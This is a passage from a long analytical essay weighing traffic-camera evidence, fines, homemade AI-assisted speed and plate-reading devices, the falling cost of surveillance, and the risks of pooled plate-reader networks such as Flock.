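The evidence on red-light cameras is more mixed. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* (Cohn, Kakar and colleagues, 2020) combined 38 studies, most of them from the United States and Australia. Cameras reduced injury crashes by 20 percent and right-angle crashes, in which one car hits the side of another, by 24 percent. Rear-end crashes rose by 19 percent, probably because some drivers brake hard at a yellow light when the driver behind expects them to go through.

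At a junction with ten right-angle and ten rear-end crashes a year, these figures would mean 7.6 right-angle and 11.9 rear-end crashes. The total would fall only from 20 to 19.5, which fits the reviewers' finding that the effect on total crashes is unclear. Having fewer right-angle crashes and more rear-end ones can still be worthwhile, since a car's side protects its occupants less than its boot does.

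A review by Erke, summarised in *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, found a worse trade-off, with right-angle crashes falling by about 10 percent and rear-end crashes rising by 40 percent. Cohn and colleagues, who searched for studies only up to June 2015, also rated only five of their 38 studies as having a low risk of bias. Studies that allowed for regression to the mean tended to find smaller falls in right-angle injury crashes, and in the studies with better controls the fall in right-angle crashes was no longer statistically significant.

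Some large American cities have since switched their cameras off, and Hu, the IIHS researcher, told the Miami Herald (2026) that fatal crashes at junctions with traffic lights then rose in those cities. The cities didn't make that choice at random either, but regression to the mean can't easily explain a rise in crashes after cameras are switched off.

### Doubts about the fine

The Fines and Fees Justice Center, an American group that campaigns against heavy reliance on fines, disputes the benefit of ticketing. Streetsblog USA's *Is Automated Enforcement Making U.S. Cities Safer or Just Raising Revenue?*, from March 2024, quotes the group's report as finding "little evidence" that enforcement based simply on fines improves safety. Tim Curry, the group's policy and research director, accepts that speed cameras have reduced collisions by 20 to 37 percent, but objects that no study has conclusively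 separated the effect of the fine from that of the camera.

He has two further reasons to doubt the value of fines. A ticket that arrives weeks later may not change a habit, because people respond best to immediate consequences. And some studies have found that roadside signs displaying a driver's speed, which carry no penalty, cut the number of drivers going more than 10 mph over the limit by 30 to 50 percent.

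Signs may need to stay up to keep working, though. In Maryland, researchers tested a programme that combined speed signs with wide lane lines and a publicity campaign. IIHS's *Multipronged anti-speeding effort succeeds in slowing traffic* reports that after the signs came down and the lines went back to normal width, the odds of speeding by any amount were still 37 percent lower than before the programme, but the odds of going more than 10 mph over the limit were 12 percent higher. The test covered only one road, which the state had just repaved, and the smoother surface may have encouraged some drivers to go faster.

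Fines don't stop the worst drivers. Rudick describes "super speeders" in New York who ignore their fines and keep speeding. Curry's strongest alternative is to change the road, which slows everyone whether or not they care about tickets. A speed hump costs $1,000 to $8,000, while New York City spent about $4,000 per camera on maintenance.

### Replacing the roadside stop

American police make about 50,000 traffic stops a day, and a few end in a death. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law post describes two such deaths. An officer in South Carolina shot Walter Scott from behind after stopping him over a brake light, and another officer shot Daunte Wright, 20, in his car after a stop for expired plates. Camera enforcement avoids these encounters because the ticket goes to the owner by mail. Cohn and colleagues note that it also avoids high-speed chases, leaves a physical record and frees officers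 for other work.

Supporters also like that cameras don't rely on an officer's discretion. Researchers at the University of South Carolina reviewed 20 million stops in North Carolina over 14 years. They found that officers were 63 percent more likely to stop Black drivers than white drivers, even though Black drivers drove 16 percent less. During a stop, officers were 115 percent more likely to search Black drivers. A speed camera applies the same threshold to every car, but camera tickets also show racial disparities, partly because of where cities place the cameras.

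This argument depends on cameras replacing police stops rather than just adding tickets. In 2013, Washington's speed cameras produced more than 580,000 tickets, while its officers wrote roughly 80,000. Those figures can't show whether officers stopped more people before the cameras arrived. The Fines and Fees Justice Center says there is little evidence that cameras reduce contact with the police, because the Supreme Court allows officers to use a minor traffic offence as a pretext for investigating something else. Cameras give officers no reason to give up these pretext stops.

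A city could make the argument much stronger by telling its officers to stop fewer people for speeding when it installs cameras. Researchers could then compare its stops with those in similar cities.

### A street counter in Portland

BikePortland's *Portlander creates AI-powered device to monitor street health*, from March 2025, describes a small box with a camera that Matt Zajack, a data consultant in Portland, Oregon, has on his garage. The device, called Traffic Monitor, counts passing cars, bicycles, pedestrians and dogs, and shows passers-by the totals on an LED display. Around noon on a cold, wet Monday, the display showed 78 bicycles, 144 pedestrians and 242 cars, so nearly half of the traffic wasn't cars.

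Zajack chairs his neighbourhood association and belongs to a cycling group, Bike Loud PDX. Residents who want a street redesigned need data to persuade the city, but the city's counts may be years old, come from a different spot or include only cars. Commercial monitoring systems cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Zajack's system costs about $400 to build, including two cameras, a radar and an air-quality sensor.

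According to Hackaday, a website for hardware hobbyists, a Raspberry Pi 5 with an AI accelerator recognises the objects, and the radar measures their speed and direction. Zajack says in the comments that the radar easily doubles the cost of a build, but he included it because it has passed the same certification test as police speed guns, which helps when residents take their figures to a city. The radar also avoids the errors of estimating speed from video.

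BikePortland reports that the device does all its processing itself and deletes images within seconds. It keeps a record of each event, which the owner can download or upload to a shared site without identifying details. Hackaday describes the system as collecting images of everything that passes, which suggests less privacy. Since the software is open source, an owner could probably change it to keep the images. BikePortland points out that nobody can enforce the deletion, and Zajack replies that the same is true of any security camera. On a quiet street, even records without images could identify a regular passer-by.

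Zajack wants Portland to accept data from residents or install the devices itself. He would like residents to pool their counts, much as volunteers with backyard weather stations do. Portlanders for Clean Air, a local nonprofit, bought one of his first units to measure soot from diesel trucks.

The city would have some reason to be careful with residents' data, because people who are angry about a street are more likely to put a counter there and may present its worst week. But the city can check a counter by laying its own tubes beside it for a few days. If the two agree, the resident's months of data are probably better than the city's single survey.

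I think this is the best argument for cheap monitoring by small actors, because it doesn't depend on punishing anybody. A neighbourhood can use the counts to ask for a speed hump, which slows every driver, and the counter never has to identify anyone. Zajack needed years to develop his device, though judging by Traffi, AI coding tools would shorten the work considerably.

### Watching the officials

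Zajack also hopes that people who understand a system like his will be better at questioning official ones. Replying to a sceptical reader on BikePortland, he imagined Portland installing speed cameras and a citizens' committee requiring the vendor to fill in a public report explaining how the system works, how the vendor trained its models, where the data go, how long they are kept and how an outsider can audit them. On Hackaday he complained that most vendors sell closed systems, and argued that open tools would stop any one vendor or government from having "all the keys to the castle".

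Official oversight has often been poor, which makes public monitoring attractive. The Berkeley post notes that when the California State Auditor examined local police agencies' use of plate readers in 2020, none of the agencies had a usage and privacy policy that met state requirements. Police can look up where a resident's car has been, so supporters think residents should be able to see where patrol cars go. Sistilli's police-car camera and SparrowMap's volunteer network put this idea into practice.

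Residents could also use cheap counters to check officials' claims about their own programmes. San Francisco's evaluation, for example, has no comparison streets. Residents could put one $400 counter near each of the 33 cameras and another on a similar street without one. This would cost $26,400, less than half a percent of the $7.4 million SFMTA expects to spend on the five-year pilot. They would need people willing to host the counters, and they should start before the city installs its next cameras.

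Watching officials differs from watching neighbours because the public already has ways to act on what it learns. A newspaper can publish the figures, a council can cancel a contract and voters can remove a mayor. Residents are still at a large disadvantage, because they lack the police's access to owners' names and network of cameras. Another reader asked Zajack how he would keep the police or immigration agents from misusing his devices. Private individuals could misuse such tools too, since a program that looks for patrol cars needs only a small change to look for someone's ex-wife.

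### A neighbour's camera has no fine

The evidence that cameras make roads safer comes from public programmes that can punish drivers. Cheng and colleagues explain their results with the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of deterrence, in which people compare what they gain from an offence with what they expect it to cost. In its simplest form, a driver speeds if

b > p × F

where b is the value of the time saved, p the chance of being caught and F the penalty. If an officer catches one speeding trip in 2,000 and the fine is $250, speeding costs 12.5 cents a trip on average. A camera that catches nine in ten with a $50 fine makes it cost $45. A neighbour's camera may also catch nine in ten, but F is zero, so the expected cost is zero too.

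Drivers must also know about the penalty. In Montgomery County, 95 percent of the drivers surveyed in 2014 knew about the cameras, and most had received a ticket or knew someone who had. Hardly anyone driving past a garage knows what the box on it does. A visible camera might slow people for a while even if it can't lead to a fine, but Cheng and colleagues expect drivers to adapt once they learn a camera's limits. The older Chinese cameras reduced only the accidents linked to offences they could detect, which suggests that drivers learn what the cameras can't detect.

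The theory leaves out drivers who speed because they aren't paying attention. Speed display signs slow these drivers without a fine, and someone with a small budget could build one by connecting a radar to a display for a few hundred dollars. The Maryland results suggest that such a sign would slow ordinary drivers while it is up but do little about the most dangerous ones.

Some small actors can impose a penalty themselves. A landlord who reliably tows cars that break the parking rules will probably deter tenants who know about it. A neighbour without such power may call the police instead, which could send an officer to somebody's door because of a flag that nobody has checked and create the kind of encounter that cameras were supposed to prevent.

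Private surveillance may also make it harder to keep the public programmes with the best evidence. "Flock Off", a July 2026 article listed on Streetsblog San Francisco's *Automatic Speed Enforcement* page, argues that the business model of the surveillance company Flock has made traffic enforcement look bad by association, and that this could cost hundreds of lives. If a few neighbours' cameras caused a similar backlash, a city might lose cameras that slow drivers down and be left with ones that only record them.

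## The case that camera programmes are a warning

Critics of cheap monitoring see city camera programmes as a warning because statutes, public contracts, courts and auditors did not keep them from going wrong. Baltimore may have sent as many as 70,000 unjustified tickets, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Caution* (2024), which also argues that cities become dependent on the income. A landlord or neighbourhood group has no such oversight, so the critics expect small systems to have the same problems for longer.

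Most of the people whose work this argument draws on worry about governments and police. Extending the argument from a city to a landlord is an inference that needs its own support.

### Who finds the faults

Public oversight of plate readers has worked, though often late. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), which oversees the police in Berkeley, California, collected cases from elsewhere. In Illinois, a state audit found that Flock had broken state law by letting US border agents search the state's plate data. In Eugene, Oregon, Flock switched a camera back on after the police had ordered it off, and the police found out from a resident. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 cases of misuse, including romantic stalking and wrongful stops.

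These cases support the warning only if oversight did some good, because small actors would lose little by doing without auditors and courts that never caught anything. The Illinois breach came to light because the state had a law on who could see the data and an official with the power to check. The Eugene case is harder for critics of cheap tools to use, because an ordinary resident noticed the camera, and supporters of those tools hope residents will do that more often.

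A public ticket also makes errors easier to catch, because the owner gets a letter with a photograph and knows at once if the car was elsewhere that day. Drivers on a neighbour's list of suspicious cars get no letter, so they can't correct a mistake they don't know about, even if a court would take their side.

A group can also adopt cameras with very little scrutiny. Flock's first customers were homeowners' associations, whose boards could approve a subscription of $2,000 to $3,000 a year without a lengthy procurement process. This account comes from *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities*, published by a16z, one of Flock's investors. According to *Surveillance Deputies* (2023), the state regularly seeks access to data from devices that civilians buy and install, so the police could see pictures from cameras that no council voted on.

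*Privacy Nicks* (2024) gives a reason to expect the law to respond slowly. What counts as a privacy violation depends on social norms, and those norms change as people get used to being watched. If the law ignores each doorbell camera because the intrusion is tiny, people gradually accept more cameras, and the norm that was supposed to protect them weakens.

### Money that keeps a faulty programme going

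The Fines and Fees Justice Center objects more to fines than to traffic enforcement itself. Once a council has put camera income into its budget, issuing fewer tickets means finding the money elsewhere. Spending the income on safer streets doesn't solve this, because that work then depends on people continuing to speed. The group says a programme that changes behaviour should lead to fewer tickets and fewer crashes over time. If it doesn't, the city should question the programme.

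Collecting payment can also replace safety as the goal. According to figures the group cites, 35 percent of Americans whose licences were suspended for unsafe driving committed another moving violation during the suspension, compared with only 7 percent of those suspended for other reasons, such as unpaid court debt. Taking licences from people who don't pay therefore removes mostly safer drivers, while a dangerous driver who pays every ticket can stay on the road.

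*Automated Stategraft* (Gipson Rankin, Moses and Powers, 2024) makes the stronger accusation that cameras speed up stategraft and take the money disproportionately from Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. Stategraft means that public officials illegally transfer people's property to the public purse. The paper's example is Rodney Perry, a young Chicago entrepreneur who got eleven tickets within a year for driving slightly over a new, stricter threshold. He owed more than $700, the city clamped his car, and he had to borrow to pay. The paper also predicts that facial recognition will add its own biases and push more of the burden of proof onto the accused.

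The word "illegally" needs strong evidence to support it. Perry's treatment was harsh, but a ticket that follows the city's rules isn't obviously illegal. A more modest claim is that cameras take money from the people who can least afford it and give cities a reason to continue. That could be true even if every ticket were lawful, and it depends on who gets the tickets.

Most small actors, such as someone who counts cars from a garage, earn nothing from a flag. But a homeowners' association may be able to fine its members, and a towing company earns money from every car it takes. A towing company that built its own parking detector would profit from wrong flags as well as right ones, and no city official would review them first.

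### What it costs to follow a person

Critics also argue that cheap surveillance is a danger in itself. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices of the US Supreme Court called this a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and five thought that tracking someone for that long invaded privacy even if the police did not physically attach a device. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks took a large team, so the police rarely did it.

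Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put prices on that protection by estimating what it costs federal agents to follow one vehicle secretly and continuously. An FBI agent cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits for 2,600 hours of work, or $50 an hour. A lone agent is easy to spot and can easily lose the target, so their standard team has five agents, who surround the target and hand over to one another. They counted only the costs that each new case adds, which leaves out equipment and the time agents later spend studying the data.

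| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Two agents in a car, following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| Two agents in a car, using a device that imitates a phone mast | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| GPS tracker on the target's car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
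| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The GPS figure covers $40 for a month's service and the time of two agents, who spend an hour fitting the tracker and another hour removing it. Five cars cost 770 times as much. Bankston and Soltani propose, as a rule of thumb for courts, that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, and that the Fourth Amendment should then apply.

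The rule fits the Supreme Court's decisions fairly well. The Court let the police use beepers on public roads in 1983, and a beeper is only about 2.6 times cheaper than following someone with five cars. But the rule is stricter than Alito's opinion, which accepted fairly short tracking. Over a single day, GPS tracking costs $10 an hour against $113 for a beeper, an elevenfold difference, so the rule would protect a driver from even one day of it. Bankston and Soltani admit that drawing the line at a tenfold difference is somewhat arbitrary.

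Their best illustration is the FBI, which had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use when the Court decided *Jones*. Following that many people with five agents each would take 15,000 agents, and the FBI had 13,785. Round-the-clock surveillance would take even more, because agents work in shifts. Keeping five agents on duty at all times requires 840 hours of work a week for each target, or about 17 agents working 50 hours each. For 3,000 targets, that makes roughly 50,000 agents.

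### The same sum for a homemade camera

A camera on a garage doesn't follow anyone, so its nearest human equivalent is a person who stands outside and writes down every plate. At $50 an hour, doing that around the clock for 28 days would cost $33,600.

Suppose the camera costs $180, as Sistilli's did, and a small computer costs $150. A month's use of a coding agent costs $20 and electricity about $1. The owner spends ten hours on the project, valued at the same $50 an hour. The total is $851, or $1.27 an hour, about a fortieth of the person's hourly cost. Bankston and Soltani leave out equipment, but this total includes it because a householder can't spread its cost over hundreds of investigations. The comparison assumes the software reads plates as well as a person would.

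Tracking a car across a town takes many cameras. If the town has 100 junctions, and each camera after the first needs $330 of equipment and two hours of work, the network costs about $43,000 for the first month. That is a little under a quarter of the cost of following the target with five cars, so the network doesn't meet the tenfold rule for a single target. It does for three targets, because following them would cost three times as much while the cameras would cost the same. The cameras would also record everyone else in town at no extra cost. Bankston and Soltani make the same point about mass tracking in general, that the cost per target approaches zero as the number of targets grows.

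A coding agent lowers the price less than this suggests. With an hour of upkeep a month, the single homemade camera costs about $1,460 over a year, between half and three quarters of the early Flock subscription. If the owner's time isn't counted, it costs about $360, still more than a tenth of the subscription. Measured this way, most of the fall in cost came with commercial plate readers. The agent mainly removes the vendor and any limits in the vendor's contract on how the customer may use the pictures.

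AI makes a bigger difference to going through the recordings, which Bankston and Soltani left out. Watching a month of video (672 hours) at eight times normal speed takes 84 hours, or $4,200 at the agent's rate, and few people would bother. Software that lists the plates makes most of that work unnecessary. Stanley (2025), of the American Civil Liberties Union, observes in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* that nobody wants to pay human officers to watch places where almost nothing happens. He fears that a machine will do it instead.

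Lawyers speak of "practical obscurity" when records are private only because searching them takes too much effort. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, McKenzie gives the example of FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. It receives about four million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them, but a language model could read them all.

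### Keeping some friction

Some critics would object even to a camera that never made a mistake. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that the law works tolerably partly because enforcing it takes effort. In an earlier experiment, they found that continuously sampling a typical driver's speed could produce more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip. At most two police cars watched that route on a given day, and often none did.

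Legislators set many penalties on the assumption that few offenders would get caught. When officers rarely catch anyone, a $250 fine costs a speeding driver about 12 cents a trip on average. With a camera that catches nine in ten speeders, the same fine would cost $225 a trip. Legislatures partly allowed for this by setting lower fines for camera tickets. A landlord who replaces a weekly check of the car park with a camera that runs constantly may not think to lower the towing fee.

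Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and want a government that automates one of these to keep or add human effort in another. In Modesto, California, for example, a police officer reviewed about 40 red-light cases each morning and rejected roughly one in five. Iowa City went much further, allowing a camera ticket only if an officer saw the offence and handed over the ticket on the spot, which removes most of the camera's benefit.

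Critics of automated enforcement make two main objections. Rules can't anticipate every situation, such as a driver rushing someone to hospital, and a person can make an exception that nobody wrote into the software. People also sometimes need to break laws to change them, as Gandhi and Martin Luther King did. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) raises a similar concern about searches such as DNA matching. These can hide a person's identity from the police until the match is very probably right, but the article argues that they are still dangerous because they detect crime too well.

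Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Jon Penney, a legal scholar, extend the point to society as a whole in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They compare future monitoring to "automated speed cameras, but on steroids", able to enforce any rule and fine people immediately. They mainly fear that people will censor themselves and conform. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, they argue, went from immoral and illegal, to moral but still illegal, to moral and legal. This happened because people broke the law for years and showed others that nothing terrible happened. If monitoring had stopped them at the start, opinion might never have changed.

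This is a plausible mechanism, not a measurement. It also concerns a state, which has a power to punish that a neighbour lacks. But people in illegal relationships had to hide from their neighbours as well as from the police. A log of which cars stayed overnight outside which houses would have exposed many of them, even if the person keeping it had no power to fine anyone.

### Expense and the people it never protected

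A serious weakness in the critics' theory is that high costs never protected the people whom the powerful chose to follow. Schneier and Penney mention the FBI's wiretaps, opened mail, informants and paper index cards on alleged communists in the 1950s and 1960s, and East Germany's network of human watchers. At Bankston and Soltani's prices, $10 million pays for following 54 people for a month each. That is plenty for an agency that wants to frighten the leaders of a movement, and high costs protected only the other members, who were not important enough to follow.

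The cost of surveillance protected people even less from someone with a personal obsession. A jealous ex-husband can sit outside a house himself without paying anyone $50 an hour. A cheap camera still helps him, because it keeps watching while he is at work, but for him the fall in price is much smaller than the table suggests.

Friction also protects offenders. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* summarises an argument made in The Atlantic by Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that plate readers help police solve more crimes, which prevents others. An August 2026 column in Jewish World Review quotes the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, as saying its cameras have helped solve 15 murders, 17 kidnappings and nearly 100 shootings since 2024. These figures don't show how many of the cases police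 would have solved without the cameras. Tech Policy Press' *Unless Flock Is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow* disputes that plate readers have caused large falls in crime, because crime also fell after the pandemic in places without them.

In *The Digital Panopticon*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Fox (2026) responds to Lehman. Fox accepts that the certainty of being caught deters crime, but says a free society has to accept some risk. He asks Lehman to imagine a police camera pointed at his front door, which would deter burglars but also record when his children leave for school. The example works well for cameras that watch homes, but it doesn't help a city decide how much crime to accept in exchange for fewer cameras on its main roads.

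Hartzog and colleagues also concede that keeping people in the process often preserves police discretion, along with the racial bias that supporters of cameras hope to avoid.

These replies are strongest for serious crimes, since hardly anyone wants murderers to benefit from inefficient policing. A landlord or neighbourhood group mostly watches for minor things, such as a car in the wrong space, and almost everyone breaks such rules occasionally. The case for friction is therefore more convincing for systems run by small actors than for a police search for a kidnapper, although the argument was originally about the police.

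The low cost of these tools explains why there will be more monitoring, but it doesn't show that the monitoring will go badly. To argue that, critics need evidence from the record of traffic cameras. The record is reassuring if cities usually found their own errors quickly and refunded drivers. But if courts, auditors and reporters did most of the correcting, a system without those outside checks is much more worrying. The critics' argument also depends on existing law leaving private builders largely alone, since a landlord whom a tenant can easily take to court faces checks more like those on a city.

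## The case that the comparison misleads

Sceptics doubt that a city's traffic camera programme is a good guide to a neighbour's monitoring system. Supporters and critics of cheap monitoring both assume it is, though they draw opposite lessons from it. Some sceptics point out that hobbyists could build such systems years before coding agents existed, but few did. Others say a traffic camera matters because the state fines the person it identifies, which a neighbour can't do. Others worry a great deal about surveillance, but mainly about large networks that share what they record.

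### Homemade cameras before coding agents

In March 2016 a hobbyist known as gregtinkers published a speed camera program for the Raspberry Pi. His brother-in-law had complained on Facebook about speeding on his street, and the local police didn't have the resources to enforce the limit. According to Hackaday, the program tracks each moving object across the part of the picture showing the road and calculates its speed from how long it takes to cross.

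In *Car Speed Detection*, gregtinkers tells users to enter the distance from the lens to the middle of the road. The program needs this distance because a camera with viewing angle θ at distance d sees a stretch of road 2d × tan(θ/2) long. A 53-degree lens 15 metres away sees about 15 metres of road.

One Hackaday reader, a retired man called John, adapted the code to run on three Raspberry Pis. When the middle one detected a speeding car, it signalled one of the others to photograph the number plate. The equipment cost him less than £100.

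Hobbyists were building plate readers too. Tait Brown made one after learning that police in the Australian state of Victoria might spend about $86 million to equip 220 cars, or roughly $391,000 each. He ran free software on dashcam footage and looked up each plate on the state's public registration website. The software once misread an M as an H, then read it correctly a few frames later. HackerNoon describes another homemade reader that cost a few hundred dollars. Its builder put the police cost at $78,636 a car.

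List (2020) reports in *Now You Can Be Big Brother Too* that Robert Lucian Chiriac fitted a license plate reader to his Land Rover in 2020. He built it mostly from existing parts. Hill explains in *Raspberry Pi Project Uses Artificial Intelligence to Detect License Plates* that one model finds the plate, another finds the characters on it and a third reads them.

Beginners also had instructions. PyImageSearch's *OpenCV Vehicle Detection, Tracking, and Speed Estimation* (2019) teaches readers to build a neighbourhood speed camera, and Raspberry Pi Official Magazine's *ANPR* tutorial says they don't need to be machine learning experts to read number plates.

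The easiest version came in 2021. Streetsblog's *How to Build a Cheap Homemade Speed Camera* describes how Adam Balsam, of Boston's North End, connected a webcam to a $35 Raspberry Pi and installed a free program by Claude Pageau, a retired IT analyst. Setup took a couple of hours. In a week of recording on a street with a daycare centre, the average speed was about 18 mph, but somebody drove faster than 40 mph roughly every 90 minutes, or about 112 times in the week at that rate.

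### Whether cheaper code changes anything

These projects found imitators, but homemade cameras did not become common. A sceptic could conclude that code was never the obstacle, so cheaper code won't change much. Nobody prominent seems to have made this argument about surveillance. A Hackaday reader came close in passing, writing that people could have built such cameras "for DECADES, but haven't", though his main complaint was that cheap technology lets idiots play at law enforcement.

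Other readers of the same article named obstacles that an agent can't remove. Private individuals can't access vehicle owners' records. The police are unlikely to certify a device if its owner can change the software at any time. And if a police force doesn't have enough officers to watch a street, a week of pictures from a resident won't fix the shortage.

Willison (2026) offers a good answer, although he was writing about household gadgets. He keeps hearing from people who have used coding agents to reverse-engineer and automate devices in their homes. He says this was always possible but rarely worth the effort, especially since a change to the device could break the program and leave its owner with endless maintenance. Agents have made it easy to try, fail and start again.

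His point can be put as a simple inequality. A person has reason to attempt a project when

p × V > h × w

where p is the chance that it works, V what a working system is worth to them, h the hours it takes and w the value of an hour. Suppose a resident values an hour at $50 and expects to spend 20 hours on a camera with an even chance of success. The attempt makes sense only if the camera is worth more than $2,000. If an agent cuts the work to two hours and raises the chance of success to 80 percent, the threshold falls to $125.

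The same is true of upkeep. Brown's program relied on a government web page that the state could redesign at any time, and fixing the program after each redesign might have taken him an evening. An agent could probably do it in minutes.

Balsam's camera took only a couple of hours to build, before agents existed, which is a problem for Willison's answer. Building one was already easy for people who knew some Python, yet few of them did. Agents should matter more to people who can't program, and to anyone who wants a rule that no hobbyist has already written. Balsam could download a program that measured speed, but a landlord who wanted a list of cars that stayed overnight more than three times a week would probably have had to write one.

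The evidence on software in general has moved in Willison's favour. In September 2025 the programmer Mike Judge asked why, if AI made developers so productive, nobody could see a flood of "shovelware", meaning masses of low-quality software. Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, replied that much of Judge's data ended around March or April 2025, just as the tools became useful. Santo (2026), in *The shovelware cometh*, had found the question compelling when Judge asked it, but his later title suggests that the flood had started. New apps in Apple's App Store jumped 84 percent in one quarter, according to The Information's *The Vibe Coding Effect?*

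None of this is a count of cameras. The general question also stayed open until at least March, when Conffab's *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) still presented it as reasonable.

### Harm without a fine

A neighbour can't fine anyone, so on this view the due process failures of camera programmes have no equivalent when the camera is on a private driveway. This argument too has no well-known advocate. The closest are hobbyists, such as one of List's readers, who wrote that a homemade plate reader raises no privacy issues because it has no access to the motor vehicle database.

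The argument is right about some systems. A resident who counts cars from a garage doesn't need type approval or a hearing officer, because nothing happens to the drivers. But mistaken or malicious use of a camera can hurt someone even when no fine is issued.

Stalking is the best-documented example, though the known culprits are police officers. The Institute for Justice has identified at least 20 cases of officers using plate readers to track romantic interests (Silva 2026, *What to know about Flock Safety*). Departments learned of most of these cases because a victim reported them. The Record cites a Washington Post investigation that found at least 50 officers charged with misusing Flock's tools. None of these officers needed the power to fine. They did have access to a large network, but someone who knows where an ex-partner lives could use one camera near her home to learn when she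 leaves and who visits.

People can also take it upon themselves to investigate crimes. An IT employee at the University of Georgia's police department ran 85 unauthorised searches about a theft from a business and a hit-and-run involving his wife, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce* (2026). Like a neighbour trying to solve a crime, he had no authority to investigate, but he had far better data.

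Anyone with a website can publicly shame drivers. One Hackaday reader suggested that the 2016 camera should post a picture of every speeding car on social media and tag the local police. A driver whose speed the program got wrong would have no hearing and might not know that the picture existed. Measurements can also clear people of blame. Another reader recalled residents who blamed churchgoers for speeding until a police radar trailer showed that the residents themselves were speeding on their way to and from work.

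Landlords have more power over tenants than neighbours do. Suppose a landlord's camera records a visitor's car outside a flat on 20 nights in a month, and the lease forbids extra occupants. In most of the United States the landlord must go to court to evict the tenant, who can then dispute the camera's records. But a landlord can often decline to renew a lease without giving a reason, and the tenant may never learn that the records influenced the decision.

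Private surveillance tools come closest to repeating the problems of traffic cameras when their owners report someone to the police, because the state can then act on a private flag. Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) describes how police in Colorado wrongly accused a woman of theft because cameras had recorded her car near some stolen parcels. The police could search those cameras, but a neighbour's log would have supported the same bad inference. If 60 cars passed during the hour of a theft and the thief was in one of them, the log alone gives each driver a 1 in 60 chance of being the thief.

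Businesses can turn people away because a system flagged them. The drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot known shoplifters, and it went so badly that it led to a lawsuit and a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. J. B. Crawford, in *Flock and Urban Surveillance*, adds that the settlement barred the company from using facial recognition for five years.

The lack of a fine therefore protects people less than it seems to. It also removes a limit on the damage, since someone falsely accused can lose a home or a friendship rather than a fixed sum such as $50.

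### How Flock pools plate records

Crawford, who once sat on a commission that oversaw the Albuquerque police, is the clearest proponent of the view that networks are the real danger. He has a camera on his own house and has read number plates at home with cheap equipment. Most video cameras don't worry him, because owners traditionally stored the recordings locally and looked at them only after something happened, but he expects Flock to lead to "enormous abuse". The ACLU of San Diego similarly distinguishes a reader that checks plates against a list and deletes the rest from a network that records people's comings and goings across the country.

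A Flock camera captures a car's plate, the time and place, and details such as dents and bumper stickers, according to Grady Newsource. The ACLU explains that the pictures go to a central database that Flock runs, whether the camera belongs to a police department or a homeowners' association. Flock's software then compares each plate with state police watchlists and an FBI database, and private customers can add their own watchlists.

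Police departments choose how widely to share their camera data. According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement by its chief executive, Garrett Langley, a department can share with one other department, every department within a chosen radius, its whole state or nobody. It can also join National Lookup, which lets officers search for a complete plate number across the cameras of all the other departments that have joined. Flock turned this feature off in states such as California that forbid sharing across state borders.

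These choices limit Flock less than they seem to. Stanley (2025), in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*, reports that the company's default contract gives it a permanent licence to disclose a department's data "for investigative purposes". Boston's police negotiated different terms. Stanley also reports that three quarters of Flock's police customers had joined National Lookup, and that outside agencies searched Virginia drivers' records more than seven million times in one year.

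A homeowners' association can give its pictures to the police, but Langley says private customers never see police data. Companies can also share watchlists with each other. If one shop adds a car, every subscriber to that list gets an alert the next time a Flock camera detects it. The ACLU of San Diego fears that companies will use these lists against labour activists and unwelcome customers.

Flock sells to businesses, apartment complexes, schools and houses of worship as well as the police. Crawford estimates that a typical camera costs about $4,000 plus $3,000 a year, and has heard of five-figure prices for Motorola's older systems. Flock's cameras can run on solar power, so a neighbourhood doesn't need a utility crew to install one. Flock Safety (2025) told neighbourhood groups that residents without an association can form a company to buy cameras together. In Las Vegas and the San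 Francisco Bay Area, rich donors have bought surveillance technology for the police, which can keep the purchase outside public records laws. Crawford notes that low-crime neighbourhoods sometimes have the most plate readers, because they can afford them.

The network around Atlanta grew quickly. Police in the suburb of Alpharetta started using Flock through homeowners' associations as early as 2019, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Alpharetta Police Department*. WIRED's *Atlanta Suburb Shared Flock Data with More Than 2,000 Orgs* (2026) reports that by 2026 the suburb, with about 67,000 people and several dozen cameras, was sharing data with more than 2,000 organisations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that nearby Gwinnett County grew from 10 cameras in 2018 to 1,100.

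### What pooling adds

Suppose each camera in a town catches 2 percent of a driver's trips, independently of the others. Someone who can search 100 cameras would then find 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, of the trips. Real cameras cluster on main roads, so the true figure would differ, but a commuter can pass many cameras. *Flock was founded in Atlanta* (Rose and Hurley, 2026) describes a man whose six-mile drive home takes him past 22 "eyes".

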